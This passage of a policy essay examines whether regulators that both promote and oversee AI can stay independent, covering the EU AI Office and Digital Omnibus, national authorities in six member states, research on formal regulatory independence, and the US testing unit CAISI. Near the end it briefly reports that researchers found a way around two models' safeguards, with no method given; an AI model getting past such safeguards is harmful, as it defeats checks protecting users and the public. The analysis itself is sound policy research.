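| High-risk uses, such as hiring | From 2 August 2026 | When standards are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | When standards are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Governments encourage companies to improve it | Companies must take measures to support it |
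| Registering systems that a developer considers exempt from the high-risk rules | Required | Not required | Required, with less information |

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the official reasons. Technical standards, national authorities and the arrangements for checking products were all late, so companies faced a heavier burden than lawmakers had expected. These delays were real, and a regulator with no interest in promoting AI might also have hesitated to enforce rules that companies did not yet know how to follow. But the Commission had contributed to the problem by missing the Act's February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

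Critics saw the proposal as a concession to industry. Civil society groups called the wider package of digital reforms a rollback of people's rights. According to Uuk's summary, a New York Times article found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. DG CONNECT's own classification partly supports the critics' reading, since the AI Office's website lists the Omnibus under initiatives "promoting the development and adoption of AI", next to Apply AI and GenAI4EU.

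The differences between the proposal and the final law are more revealing. The Commission asked for weaker rules on staff knowledge and registration than elected lawmakers would accept. Its role in promoting AI would explain this if it had influenced the Commission's view of the law it enforces, but so would a wish to save the Office paperwork.

Lawmakers also weakened the Act in ways the Commission had not requested. They added special treatment for machinery, which the original proposal did not cover. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes this as part of the compromise they reached in May. An independent agency could not have prevented this change, because lawmakers can rewrite any regulator's statute.

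The machinery change is also connected to a dispute about von der Leyen's choice of adviser. In June 2026 she appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of the engineering company Siemens, as special envoy for industrial AI. Stan (2026), in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire*, reported that Siemens had helped to roll back the Act only weeks earlier. Four civil society organisations took the alleged conflict of interest to the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration (*The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations*, 2026). The envoy's job is to promote AI in industry, so the appointment is little evidence about the testers, though it is better evidence of whose advice von der Leyen wants.

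The Omnibus did not delay the rules for general-purpose models, and it strengthened the Office, which enforces them. The Office alone now supervises most AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can fine companies, inspect their premises and make their promises legally binding (CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026)). A department that cared only about promotion would probably not have asked for these powers, although departments of every kind tend to want more power.

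Some of the new tasks bring the Office's two jobs closer together. The Office may set up a sandbox for the same systems it supervises, and the Commission will have to check some of these systems before they reach the market. If a product causes harm after the Office helped it through the sandbox, the Office will have to investigate a company it advised, and perhaps its own advice. National authorities can ask the Office to act on a system, and it must tell them within four months whether it will. That is a helpful check. The preamble's promise of "adequate" staff and money is weaker because it remains subject to the EU's ordinary budget process.

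### Four ways to separate the jobs

The easiest reform would be a firewall inside the Office. The Commission could amend its founding decision so that the AI Safety and Regulation units reported to a separate head, kept their drafts from investment staff, and had their own budget line. The ECB's rules for separating bank supervision from setting interest rates offer a model. A one-way firewall would still give the 36 testers access to the research units' knowledge, which defenders of the present arrangement would say they need. The larger weakness is that the Commission could remove the firewall as easily as it created it.

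The Commission could also move enforcement to a department with no AI investments. It made a similar change in 2010, when it moved responsibility for medicines policy, including the European Medicines Agency, from the commissioner for industry to the commissioner for health. In 2014 the incoming president, Jean-Claude Juncker, tried to reverse this, but backed down after doctors' groups and members of Parliament objected. For AI, the Commission might move the enforcers to the justice department. The commissioners would still make major decisions together, but the first commissioner to read the testers' draft would no longer also be responsible for AI gigafactories.

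OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, is a stronger model. It is administratively part of the Commission, but an EU law protects its investigations. Its head serves a single seven-year term, may not take instructions, and can go to the Court of Justice if the Commission threatens the office's independence. Outside experts supervise it. OLAF only investigates and recommends, so an AI body built this way would leave recalls and fines to the commissioners. It would therefore raise few problems under *Meroni*, while still protecting investigations, where the influence of promotion could most easily go unnoticed.

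A separate agency would do the most to keep oversight apart from funding. As with medicines, the agency could evaluate a product and the Commission could sign the decision. If the agency published its opinion, commissioners who rejected it would have to do so openly. The main objection is that a new agency would take years to set up. The EU's anti-money-laundering authority, which the Commission proposed in 2021, will not begin supervising financial firms directly until 2028. Developers would release many generations of AI models during a similar delay. Lawmakers could reduce the harm from the delay by leaving the present Office in charge until the agency was ready and then transferring the Office's staff to it.

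Of these options, an OLAF-style statute seems the best first step. Testers would keep their access to DG CONNECT's expertise, and lawmakers would not have to settle how much discretion they can delegate. An agency would be worth the longer wait if protected findings did not influence the commissioners.

### Evidence to watch before 2028

The AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate the Office by 2 August 2028, including whether it needs more powers and resources. By then there should be enough of a record to compare how the Office treats European and American developers in similar cases. The comparison needs to include private dialogue, because the Office could treat the French developer Mistral leniently by never sending it a formal request.

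The panel's alerts would provide another test. The Commission could publish the dates of each alert and its response, along with its reasons for any refusal, leaving out dangerous details. It could also report how often someone higher in DG CONNECT dropped a step that the AI Safety unit had recommended. Nobody outside the Commission can currently count these cases.

The Commission will write the 2028 evaluation, so it will be judging an arrangement that it proposed and benefits from. Parliament could ask the European Court of Auditors to examine the files separately and compare the testers' drafts with the final decisions.

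## Does independence in law produce independence in practice?

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, but national authorities supervise most other AI systems in the EU, from software that sorts job applicants to facial recognition for the police. Governments had wide freedom to design these authorities, and some gave them much stronger legal protection than others did.

Suppose a company with government funding sells a facial-recognition system to the national police. The national authority finds that in poor light the system often matches innocent people to wanted suspects. The interior minister wants to use the system at a summit next month, and the economy minister wants the company to have a famous first customer. Under Luxembourg's planned law, neither minister could tell the authority to drop the case, whereas in Hungary the authority is itself a minister.

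### What Article 70 requires and leaves out

Article 70 of the AI Act requires each member state to have a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, though one body can do both jobs (European Commission, *Article 70*, with the latest amendments). The market surveillance authority investigates AI systems and can order companies to correct or withdraw them. The notifying authority approves the organisations that check certain products before sale. Both must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and their members must avoid anything incompatible with their duties.

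The article is more detailed about resources. Governments must provide enough money, equipment and permanent staff, and the staff must understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety risks in depth. Every two years each government must tell the Commission whether these resources are adequate. Governments therefore assess the resources they themselves provide, and the AI Board of national representatives can only discuss the results and make recommendations.

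Article 70 has no rules on who appoints an authority's head, how long they serve or when a minister may dismiss them. It does not expressly forbid ministers from instructing an authority, and it lets an authority promote AI as well. EU lawmakers have written much stricter rules for other regulators.

| | AI Act, Article 70 | Police data protection directive (2016/680) | Electricity directive (2019/944) |
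|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Independent, impartial and unbiased | Complete independence | Independence from any other public or private body |
| Instructions | No express ban | Authority may not seek or take them | Authority may not seek or take direct instructions |
| Head's term | No rule | At least four years | Five to seven years, renewable once |
| Dismissal | No rule | Only for serious misconduct or no longer meeting the conditions for the job | Only for misconduct or no longer meeting the conditions for the job |
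| Money | Adequate resources | Separate public budget | Separate yearly budget |

### What the Court of Justice means by complete independence

The phrase "complete independence" comes from a 1995 directive on data protection. In Germany, state governments could review the decisions of the authorities that enforced privacy rules against private companies. Germany argued that these authorities needed independence only from the companies.

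The Court of Justice rejected this argument in 2010, in *Commission v Germany* (C-518/07). It held that an authority must be free from any outside influence, direct or indirect, including the government's. The risk of government interference was enough, without the Commission having to prove that any had occurred, because officials might practise "prior compliance" and decide cases the way they thought the government wanted.

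The Court's reasons why a government might interfere apply closely to AI. The government might be a partner in the project under review, want the data for taxation or policing, or favour companies that matter to the regional economy. All three motives could be present in the facial-recognition example.

Germany also argued that in a democracy, ministers who answer to parliament must control the administration. The Court replied that parliament can appoint an authority's leaders, define its powers and demand reports, and that courts can review its decisions.

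A ban on instructions does not always make a regulator independent. In 2012 the EU Court of Justice ruled against Austria even though its data protection commission took no instructions on its cases, because the commission's managing member was an official of the Federal Chancellery, the Chancellery supplied its staff, and the Chancellor could ask about any aspect of its work. Two years later the Court ruled against Hungary for cutting short its data protection commissioner's term during a reorganisation.

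The Court's 2021 ruling in another *Commission v Germany* (C-718/18) concerned the Bundesnetzagentur, the network regulator that now also handles much of Germany's AI oversight. EU energy law made national regulators responsible for the methods for calculating what companies pay to use electricity and gas networks, but the German government had prescribed those methods in detailed ordinances. The Court held that the ordinances took away decisions that EU law reserved for the regulator, and rejected Germany's argument that general rules were different from instructions in a single case. Germany changed its energy law at the end of 2023.

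A minister can therefore undermine a regulator without naming any company, for instance by prescribing how many false matches the regulator must accept when it tests facial-recognition systems. But an AI authority could not safely rely on either German case to resist this, because the Court was applying directives with stronger wording than Article 70 and has not yet decided how much protection the word "independently" gives in that article.

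### Where the AI Act demands the stricter standard

Article 74(8) of the AI Act specifies who oversees high-risk AI in policing, migration, border control, the courts and democratic processes, including biometric systems used for these purposes. The overseer must be either a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions under the police data protection directive.

The facial-recognition system needs an overseer of this kind, which makes sense because the state will use it. But the state can have just as strong an interest in a product it funds but does not use. If the same company sold hiring software to private employers, the software's overseer would need only the weaker independence that Article 70 requires, even if the government had invested in the software.

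### Who has chosen an authority so far

Governments had until 2 August 2025 to choose their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reported that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. In March 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of the 27 national contact points on the Commission's list. One version of the list, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, marks three of its eight contact points as awaiting a final national decision.

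Nine member states had designated both kinds of authority by 17 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks how governments apply the Act. Another 12 had chosen one authority, announced a choice or proposed a law, and six had chosen none. Germany and Poland have since passed their laws, bringing the total with both to at least 11 of the 27.

### Six national choices

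The table compares six countries. Luxembourg's law was still a draft in June 2026, and Ireland was still setting up its central office.

| Country | Main AI overseer | Who chooses its head | Ministers' hold over it | Does the responsible ministry promote AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Bundesnetzagentur | Government nominates; federal president appoints | AI law bans instructions only in the sensitive cases | Yes |
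| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | Prime minister | Prime minister directs the agency | Yes, the prime minister's office does |
| Spain | Spanish AI supervisory agency (AESIA) | Governing council, on its president's proposal | A state secretary is the agency's president | Yes |
| Poland | Commission on Development and Safety of AI | Lower house of parliament, with the upper house's consent | Ministers do not choose the chair | Yes, but parliament chooses the overseer's chair |
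| Ireland | 15 existing bodies, with a planned central office | Varies by body | Enterprise minister is the contact point until the office takes over | Yes |
| Luxembourg | Data protection commission | Grand duke, on the government's proposal | May not give instructions | The commission has no parent ministry directing its cases |

**Germany** has the most elaborate arrangement. Its law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt 2026), names both market surveillance and support for innovation in its short title. The Bundesnetzagentur must run at least one sandbox, train companies, commission studies and help people in the AI industry work together. When it took up its powers on 29 July 2026, its president, Klaus Müller, described it as "an enabler and point of contact for the whole AI ecosystem" (Bundesnetzagentur 2026).

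For the uses in Article 74(8), the law creates an independent chamber inside the regulator. The chamber may not seek or take instructions, and staff working for it answer only to its members. It handles each case from beginning to end, so it can open investigations as well as decide cases. It must report every year to the Bundestag, the federal parliament.

But the chamber's three members are the president and vice-presidents of the Bundesnetzagentur, which also helps companies bring AI to market. They can legally refuse a minister who wants the facial-recognition case closed, but the ban on outside influence cannot stop their other responsibilities from affecting their decisions. The Austrian ruling raises a further doubt, because the chamber borrows its staff from an agency in the economy ministry's portfolio.

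In a paper published by the Bundestag, the government gave mostly practical reasons for this design. It argued that splitting the work would make several authorities compete for scarce AI specialists and might lead them to interpret the same law differently. It also said that data protection authorities focus on fundamental rights and have no experience of regulating products. Novelli and colleagues had reached a similar view of German needs in 2024. They thought a new agency would take too long to set up and favoured giving the work to an existing one, preferably with its own centre of AI expertise. The Bundesnetzagentur now has such a centre.

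Germany's data protection authorities wanted to oversee the sensitive cases themselves. In the state authorities' *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden* (2025), the Berlin commissioner Meike Kamp said the draft would massively weaken fundamental rights. The DSK, the joint conference of federal and state authorities, added that bringing in the Bundesnetzagentur would increase bureaucracy, because the DSK's members would remain responsible for the same systems under data protection law. In the *Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026), the federal commissioner (BfDI) called the government's remark about experience a problematic generalisation and pointed out that the AI Act treats data protection authorities as the benchmark for independence.

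Experts outside these authorities were also divided. The Weizenbaum-Institut, a research institute on the digital society, welcomed the choice of an existing independent agency. In a statement to the Bundestag's digital committee, Sombetzki (2026) objected that the bill did not explain how the chamber would secure its independence and expertise.

Other parts of the law favour public bodies. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that a federal tax authority's AI system breaks the Act, it may investigate, but it needs the finance ministry's agreement to enforce the law. If they do not agree by the regulator's deadline, the case passes to the ministry, which would then be judging an authority it supervises. The government says this arrangement respects the constitution's rules on tax administration, and that the ministry must still act impartially. German authorities also may not fine public bodies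 for breaking the Act.

The Bundesnetzagentur can also advise a public body on whether its AI system is high-risk, if the responsible ministry covers the cost. It may later have to investigate a system it classified as low-risk. The law reduces this danger by requiring the regulator to publish the main reasons for its advice.

The German government expects the Bundesnetzagentur's market surveillance of AI to cost €5.8 million a year, including about 28,500 hours of staff time, or roughly 18 full-time employees. Even a fully independent authority of this size could investigate only a small share of the AI systems on the market.

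**Italy** assigned AI oversight to two government agencies in a law that took effect in October 2025. The National Cybersecurity Agency handles market surveillance, while the Agency for Digital Italy promotes AI and is also the notifying authority. The prime minister appoints and can dismiss the head of the cybersecurity agency. In November 2024 the Commission objected to the draft, reminding Italy that overseers of AI in policing, border control and justice need the same independence as data protection authorities. Parliament nevertheless kept both agencies in the final law. This separates much of the promotion from market surveillance, but both agencies ultimately answer to the prime minister's office, which also leads the national AI strategy.

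**Spain** created a dedicated AI supervisor in 2023, before any other EU country, but attached it to the digital ministry. The agency's statute makes the state secretary for digitalisation and AI its president, so the same politician leads Spain's AI programmes and presides over the agency that polices AI. A director-general handles day-to-day management, which gives the agency some distance, but a council chaired by the state secretary appoints the director-general. The agency looks like a standalone regulator on paper, but its leadership is closer to that of a ministry unit.

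Poland chose nearly the opposite combination. It put both development and safety in its new commission's name, but gave parliament a role in choosing the chair. Under the Senate's amendments of June 2026 (Senat, 2026), the Sejm, the lower house, appoints the chair with the Senate's consent. If the Senate does not vote within a month, the appointment goes ahead. The final law, published in the official journal Dziennik Ustaw, makes the commission the market surveillance authority. The digital ministry wrote the bill, according to TVP Info, and its minister is the notifying authority. A governing party with a majority in both houses could still choose an ally as chair, but it would have to do so publicly.

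**Ireland** spread market surveillance across 15 existing bodies, many of which already have some independence in their own fields. But the first national contact point was the enterprise minister, whose department promotes AI and tries to attract foreign technology companies. A planned central office would take over that role and coordinate the 15 bodies, and the government also wants it to encourage AI adoption. A company could then bring both a request for help and a safety dispute to the same office.

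Luxembourg proposed its data protection commission as the main overseer. Its members serve six-year terms, renewable once, and may not take instructions. This gives ordinary AI cases the protection that the AI Act requires only for sensitive ones. The disadvantage is that a privacy regulator may know less about whether a medical device or a lift is physically safe, though specialist regulators can help with that.

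Several other governments chose telecoms regulators to oversee AI. EU law already protects the heads of these regulators from arbitrary dismissal in their telecoms work, and that protection may carry over in practice even where the law does not extend it to AI. A head who has refused ministers' requests about telecoms for years will probably find it easier to refuse one about AI. These regulators may be more independent than their AI statutes suggest. AESIA, despite its separate status, may be less independent than it appears.

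### Does formal independence change behaviour?

Researchers have tried to measure independence both in law and in practice. Fabrizio Gilardi built the best-known index of formal independence. It scores a regulator's statute from 0 to 1 on each of five subjects: the agency head's position, the board members' positions, relations with government and parliament, finances and organisation, and regulatory powers. The overall score is the average of the five.

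In *The formal independence of regulators* (2005), Gilardi compared regulators in 17 countries and seven sectors. Governments generally gave more independence to economic regulators than to regulators of areas such as food safety and the environment. One explanation is that investors in a telephone network need assurance that politicians will not change the prices after they invest. AI overseers are partly safety regulators, so governments may give them less independence.

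The index describes statutes well, but an average can hide a serious weakness. A regulator that scored 1 on four subjects and 0 on the position of its head would get 0.8 overall, even though a minister could dismiss the head at any time. The index also does not measure whether anyone follows the statute.

Martino Maggetti's *De facto independence after delegation* (2007) compared statutes with practice at 16 regulators in Western Europe. The regulators answered questions about their dealings with politicians and with the companies they oversaw. Maggetti used fuzzy-set analysis, which looks for conditions that are always present when an outcome occurs, or that always produce it.

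Formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. A regulator's age, its membership of European networks, and the number of politicians able to block a policy change helped explain how independent it was. This supports giving oversight of AI to established regulators, which have had time to develop their own habits and have colleagues abroad. Poland's commission is new, so it starts without these advantages.

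Maggetti's result is weaker evidence against legal protection than it may seem. Legal independence could make independence in practice more likely without being necessary or sufficient for it, just as a seat belt improves the odds of surviving a crash. The sample was also small, and officials may describe themselves as more independent than they are.

In *Shall the law set them free?* (2013), Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop tested whether formal independence makes regulators more likely to be independent in practice. They used a larger international sample and measured actual independence by how often the heads of regulators lost their jobs, particularly around changes of government, rather than by regulators' opinions of themselves. Regulators with more formal independence had more actual independence by this measure.

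This is better evidence that legal protection works, but staying in office is an imperfect sign of independence, because a head who does everything the minister wants will also keep the job. Fixed terms and limits on dismissal are part of formal independence and directly reduce turnover, so the study partly shows that governments obey rules about dismissal. It cannot show whether the protected heads made decisions that ministers disliked.

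Governments can respond to such rules by choosing appointees more carefully. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik's *The politicization of regulatory agencies* (2016) examined about 700 senior appointments to more than 100 regulators in 16 Western European countries between 1996 and 2013. It found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to be appointed when the regulator had more formal independence. A minister who cannot give a regulator orders has a good reason to appoint someone who will do what the minister wants without being told, though party membership does not prove that an appointee will obey the party.

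The last two findings are compatible because a government may appoint an ally to a protected post, and the next government may be unable to remove that ally. The regulator would then be independent of the current minister but share a former minister's outlook. For AI oversight, the appointment procedure therefore deserves at least as much attention as the rules on dismissal.

In *Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making* (2018), Koop and Hanretty compared the quality of decisions by national competition authorities, using ratings from the trade publication Global Competition Review. Authorities with more formal independence from politicians had better ratings. Formal accountability, such as duties to report to parliament, had no clear effect on the ratings.

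This result is encouraging for advocates of independent AI regulators and counts against the fear that protected officials become careless. But the ratings draw heavily on competition lawyers, who often represent the companies under investigation and may value speed and predictability more than the public does. Independence may also not explain the ratings, since well-run countries may both protect their regulators and train them well. Competition authorities usually analyse markets, whereas an AI overseer may have to judge a technical danger that nobody has seen before.

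Research on central banks suggests that the effect of legal independence depends on the country. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared 72 countries in *Measuring the independence of central banks and its effect on policy outcomes* (1992). Greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the turnover of central bank governors was a better predictor of inflation. Countries that dislike inflation may also be more willing to create independent central banks, so even in industrial countries the law may not fully explain the lower inflation.

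Together, these studies make it likely that formal independence helps where governments generally obey the law, but they do not give a reliable estimate of how much. They also offer little evidence on conflicts between a regulator's own tasks. An AI regulator could score highly on Gilardi's index and still favour a company because the regulator's head wants the sandbox to succeed.

### What happened with complete independence in data protection

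Data protection authorities are a closer comparison to AI oversight. Since 2018 they have all enforced the same EU regulation with the same legal guarantee of complete independence, so differences in how strictly they enforce it must have other causes.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads many of the largest cases because several American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin. In December 2020 it proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. Other national authorities objected, and the following year, after a binding decision by their joint board, the commission fined WhatsApp €225 million. In 2023 the commission did not propose to fine Meta for transferring Europeans' data to the United States, but the board required a fine, which came to €1.2 billion.

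Ireland depends heavily on these companies for jobs and tax, and critics have long accused its regulator of leniency. The two cases show that a regulator with complete legal independence can be much more lenient than its peers. In both, foreign authorities with no similar economic interest in the companies corrected the Irish regulator. The cases do not prove that economic dependence caused the leniency, because regulators can disagree in good faith about how to calculate a fine, and a small authority with many large cases has to prioritize.

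National AI authorities can correct one another in a different way, because each can act against a dangerous system on sale in its own country, wherever the developer is based. If the French authority was too lenient with a French company's hiring software, the Polish one could investigate the same software in Poland. The Act also has a procedure for settling disagreements about a measure one authority has taken, but it helps little when an authority fails to act.

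### Testing independence on the same products

Because companies sell the same AI systems across the EU, researchers will be able to compare how different authorities treat the same product under the same law. The best sign of promotional bias would be if an authority was lenient towards systems from its own country when other authorities were not.

In a hypothetical study, researchers examine 20 systems sold throughout the EU. Ten come from countries where ministers control the overseer, and ten from countries where the law strongly protects the overseer's independence.

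| Origin of the systems | Home authority acts against | Typical foreign authority acts against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries where ministers control the overseer | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 30 percentage points |
| Countries with a legally protected overseer | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 percentage points |

Both groups of home authorities are more lenient than foreign ones, but the gap is 20 points smaller where the overseer has legal protection. A real study would need many more systems and have to account for staff numbers, complaints and access to the developer's documents. It would be more convincing if the gap narrowed after a country strengthened its overseer's protection, since that would help rule out lasting differences between countries as the cause.

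A log like the one needed to test a growth duty would supply much of the evidence, if authorities also recorded in it the date of each complaint and whether the developer had received public money. Cases that an authority closed without action matter most, because promotion is most likely to affect them and outsiders are least likely to hear of them.

Little of this evidence can exist yet. The main rules for high-risk uses do not apply until December 2027, so the German chamber's first report, due by 31 March 2027, will cover a year in which it had few such rules to enforce. German tax cases could later provide an unusually direct test. When the Bundesnetzagentur and the finance ministry cannot agree on a case, it passes to the ministry. The Bundesnetzagentur could then publish what it had wanted to do, and the ministry could publish what it did instead.

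## What happens to an oversight unit with no legal protection?

CAISI, the US government's main tester of advanced AI models, has much weaker legal protection than the independent authorities some European countries chose. No law fixes its director's term, guarantees its budget or gives its staff a right to publish. It is also part of the Commerce Department, which has a statutory duty to promote American business.

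The Biden administration founded the unit in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's laboratory for measurement and technical standards. AI companies agreed to share details of their models, but no law required them to. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described the renamed unit as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and research. The unit stayed in NIST and kept testing models, but Lutnick could drop "safety" from its name and make service to companies part of its job without a vote in Congress.

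The unit became CAISSI in the autumn of 2026, after the White House executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (29 September) directed agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI".

### Two directors and no reports

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost the director's job within days of getting it. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department thanked Burns and said it had decided to choose someone else. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) relays a different account from the Washington Post, whose anonymous sources said that the White House had forced Burns out and that officials were worried about Burns's time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration.

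Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) but did not give CyberScoop a reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of the unit while continuing to run NIST, and the unit still had no permanent director in November.

By then the unit had also stopped publishing its evaluations. On 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, about reports that the unit had been told to stop (Budd, 2026). The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), an entry in an online news tracker, attributes the instruction to Cairncross and other officials, who wanted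 publication to wait until they had implemented a new executive order. No official has publicly taken responsibility for the instruction.

In August, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked Lutnick why the unit no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Khanna (2026) also complained that the unit had lacked stable leadership under Lutnick's supervision. The questions therefore came from members of Congress in both parties, but individual members can't make an agency publish anything.

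ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the unit's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart, AISI, receives. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the unit more money and support. A company may want a competent tester to reassure its customers, but it may also expect a unit that depends on voluntary access to cause it little trouble.

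### Two readings of the move to the White House

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information. An unnamed White House official had said that three of the unit's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official, also unnamed, said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the unit. If so, the White House was already helping to run the unit when the reports stopped.

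In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press (AP) that the unit's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the unit. All the public evidence for the move therefore comes from anonymous sources, though their accounts broadly agree and come from both sides of the arrangement.

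Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. An informal reporting line makes the critics' fear harder to dismiss, because outsiders have no document showing who may give the testers orders. The unit also no longer publishes, so nobody outside government can compare what the testers found with what the president heard.

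Supporters think the move could give the unit more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce, and said the unit's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. This argument has some merit. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reported in July that the unit had played no central part in the government's biggest AI decision of the summer. Citing CNBC, it added that the unit was not among the agencies listed in "Gold Eagle", a new White House programme on software vulnerabilities. Independence is of little use if nobody consults the testers, but the administration could have consulted them without taking over their management or stopping their reports.

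### Who promotes AI and who oversees it

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, puts both jobs in one sentence. It makes it US policy "to promote AI innovation and security" by working with the private sector. The order also sets up a model review, which works as follows:

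1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, uses classified tests of cyber abilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access, so that operators of power grids, banks and hospitals can strengthen their defences.

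The review is voluntary, and the order says that this part of it does not authorise compulsory licensing. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The lobbying firm BGR reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that some in the industry had pushed for 14 days.

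The national champion's model in the release-date example might fall outside this review, because its known danger is in the laboratory and the order calls for measuring only cyber abilities. If the model did qualify, and on day 25 the testers wanted six more weeks, they would have to ask the company for them.

Formally, the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security design the review, and Commerce is only one of the offices they consult. But *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports, based on unnamed sources, that Commerce manages the reviews, which have already covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

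On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the government's work on AI. Trump said its purpose is to make sure that America "continues to lead the World" in the technology and to protect Americans' interests (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Scott Kupor, a co-chair and former Silicon Valley investor, told Curi that "we need to win". He also said that officials must take the public's worries seriously and that innovation must not face a bottleneck.

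The Force includes people who disagree about oversight. Curi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have quietly encouraged some oversight, while Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, worries that it could slow development or reduce competition. The group has 120 days to make recommendations, and it reports to Trump and Wiles. It therefore resembles two units in one ministry, with the president as the minister.

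| Body | Promotion | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Keeps the United States ahead in AI | Recommends which rules, if any, the government should make |
| Commerce Department | Helps American companies grow and export | Tests models through CAISSI and can restrict exports |
| Treasury, NSA and Homeland Security | Help businesses and public services get AI tools for cyber defence | Design the voluntary review; the NSA decides which models it covers |
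| Companies that signed the 2026 accord | Build and sell AI | Police themselves and hire outside auditors |

The accord in the last row is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the signing, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the companies will choose auditors before they know what the auditors must check.

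Kupor and other officials believe that audits sent directly to company boards can rival government oversight, because ignoring them could have severe consequences under securities law. That threat is real when a danger would also cost investors money, but weaker when most of the harm would fall on other people, such as the victims of an attack that no court could trace to a particular model.

### Eighteen days in June

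Ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out compulsory licensing in its review, his administration told Anthropic that it could no longer provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person without a licence. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told Bessent. Within about 24 hours, on 12 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic to impose the requirement.

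The restriction covered foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic, the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. Public access to Fable 5 resumed on 30 June. Wallstreetcn reports that Lutnick lifted the ban once he was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plans.

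Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce restrict exports that threaten national security. Under its "deemed export" rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. It is doubtful that these rules apply here. Rasser cites a *Harvard Law Review* analysis, which notes that when a foreigner uses a model on American servers, the software never leaves the country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his legal authority. The question was still unsettled when Rasser wrote a month later.

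The US government can therefore stop a model, at least for a while, and the decision may fall to a cabinet secretary whose department promotes the industry. But export law is a crude tool for this because it restricts who may use a model, whereas an AI safety law could require the developer to repair a particular safeguard or suspend one capability. Export law also did not require Lutnick to have the government's own testers confirm Amazon's finding or to publish his reasons.

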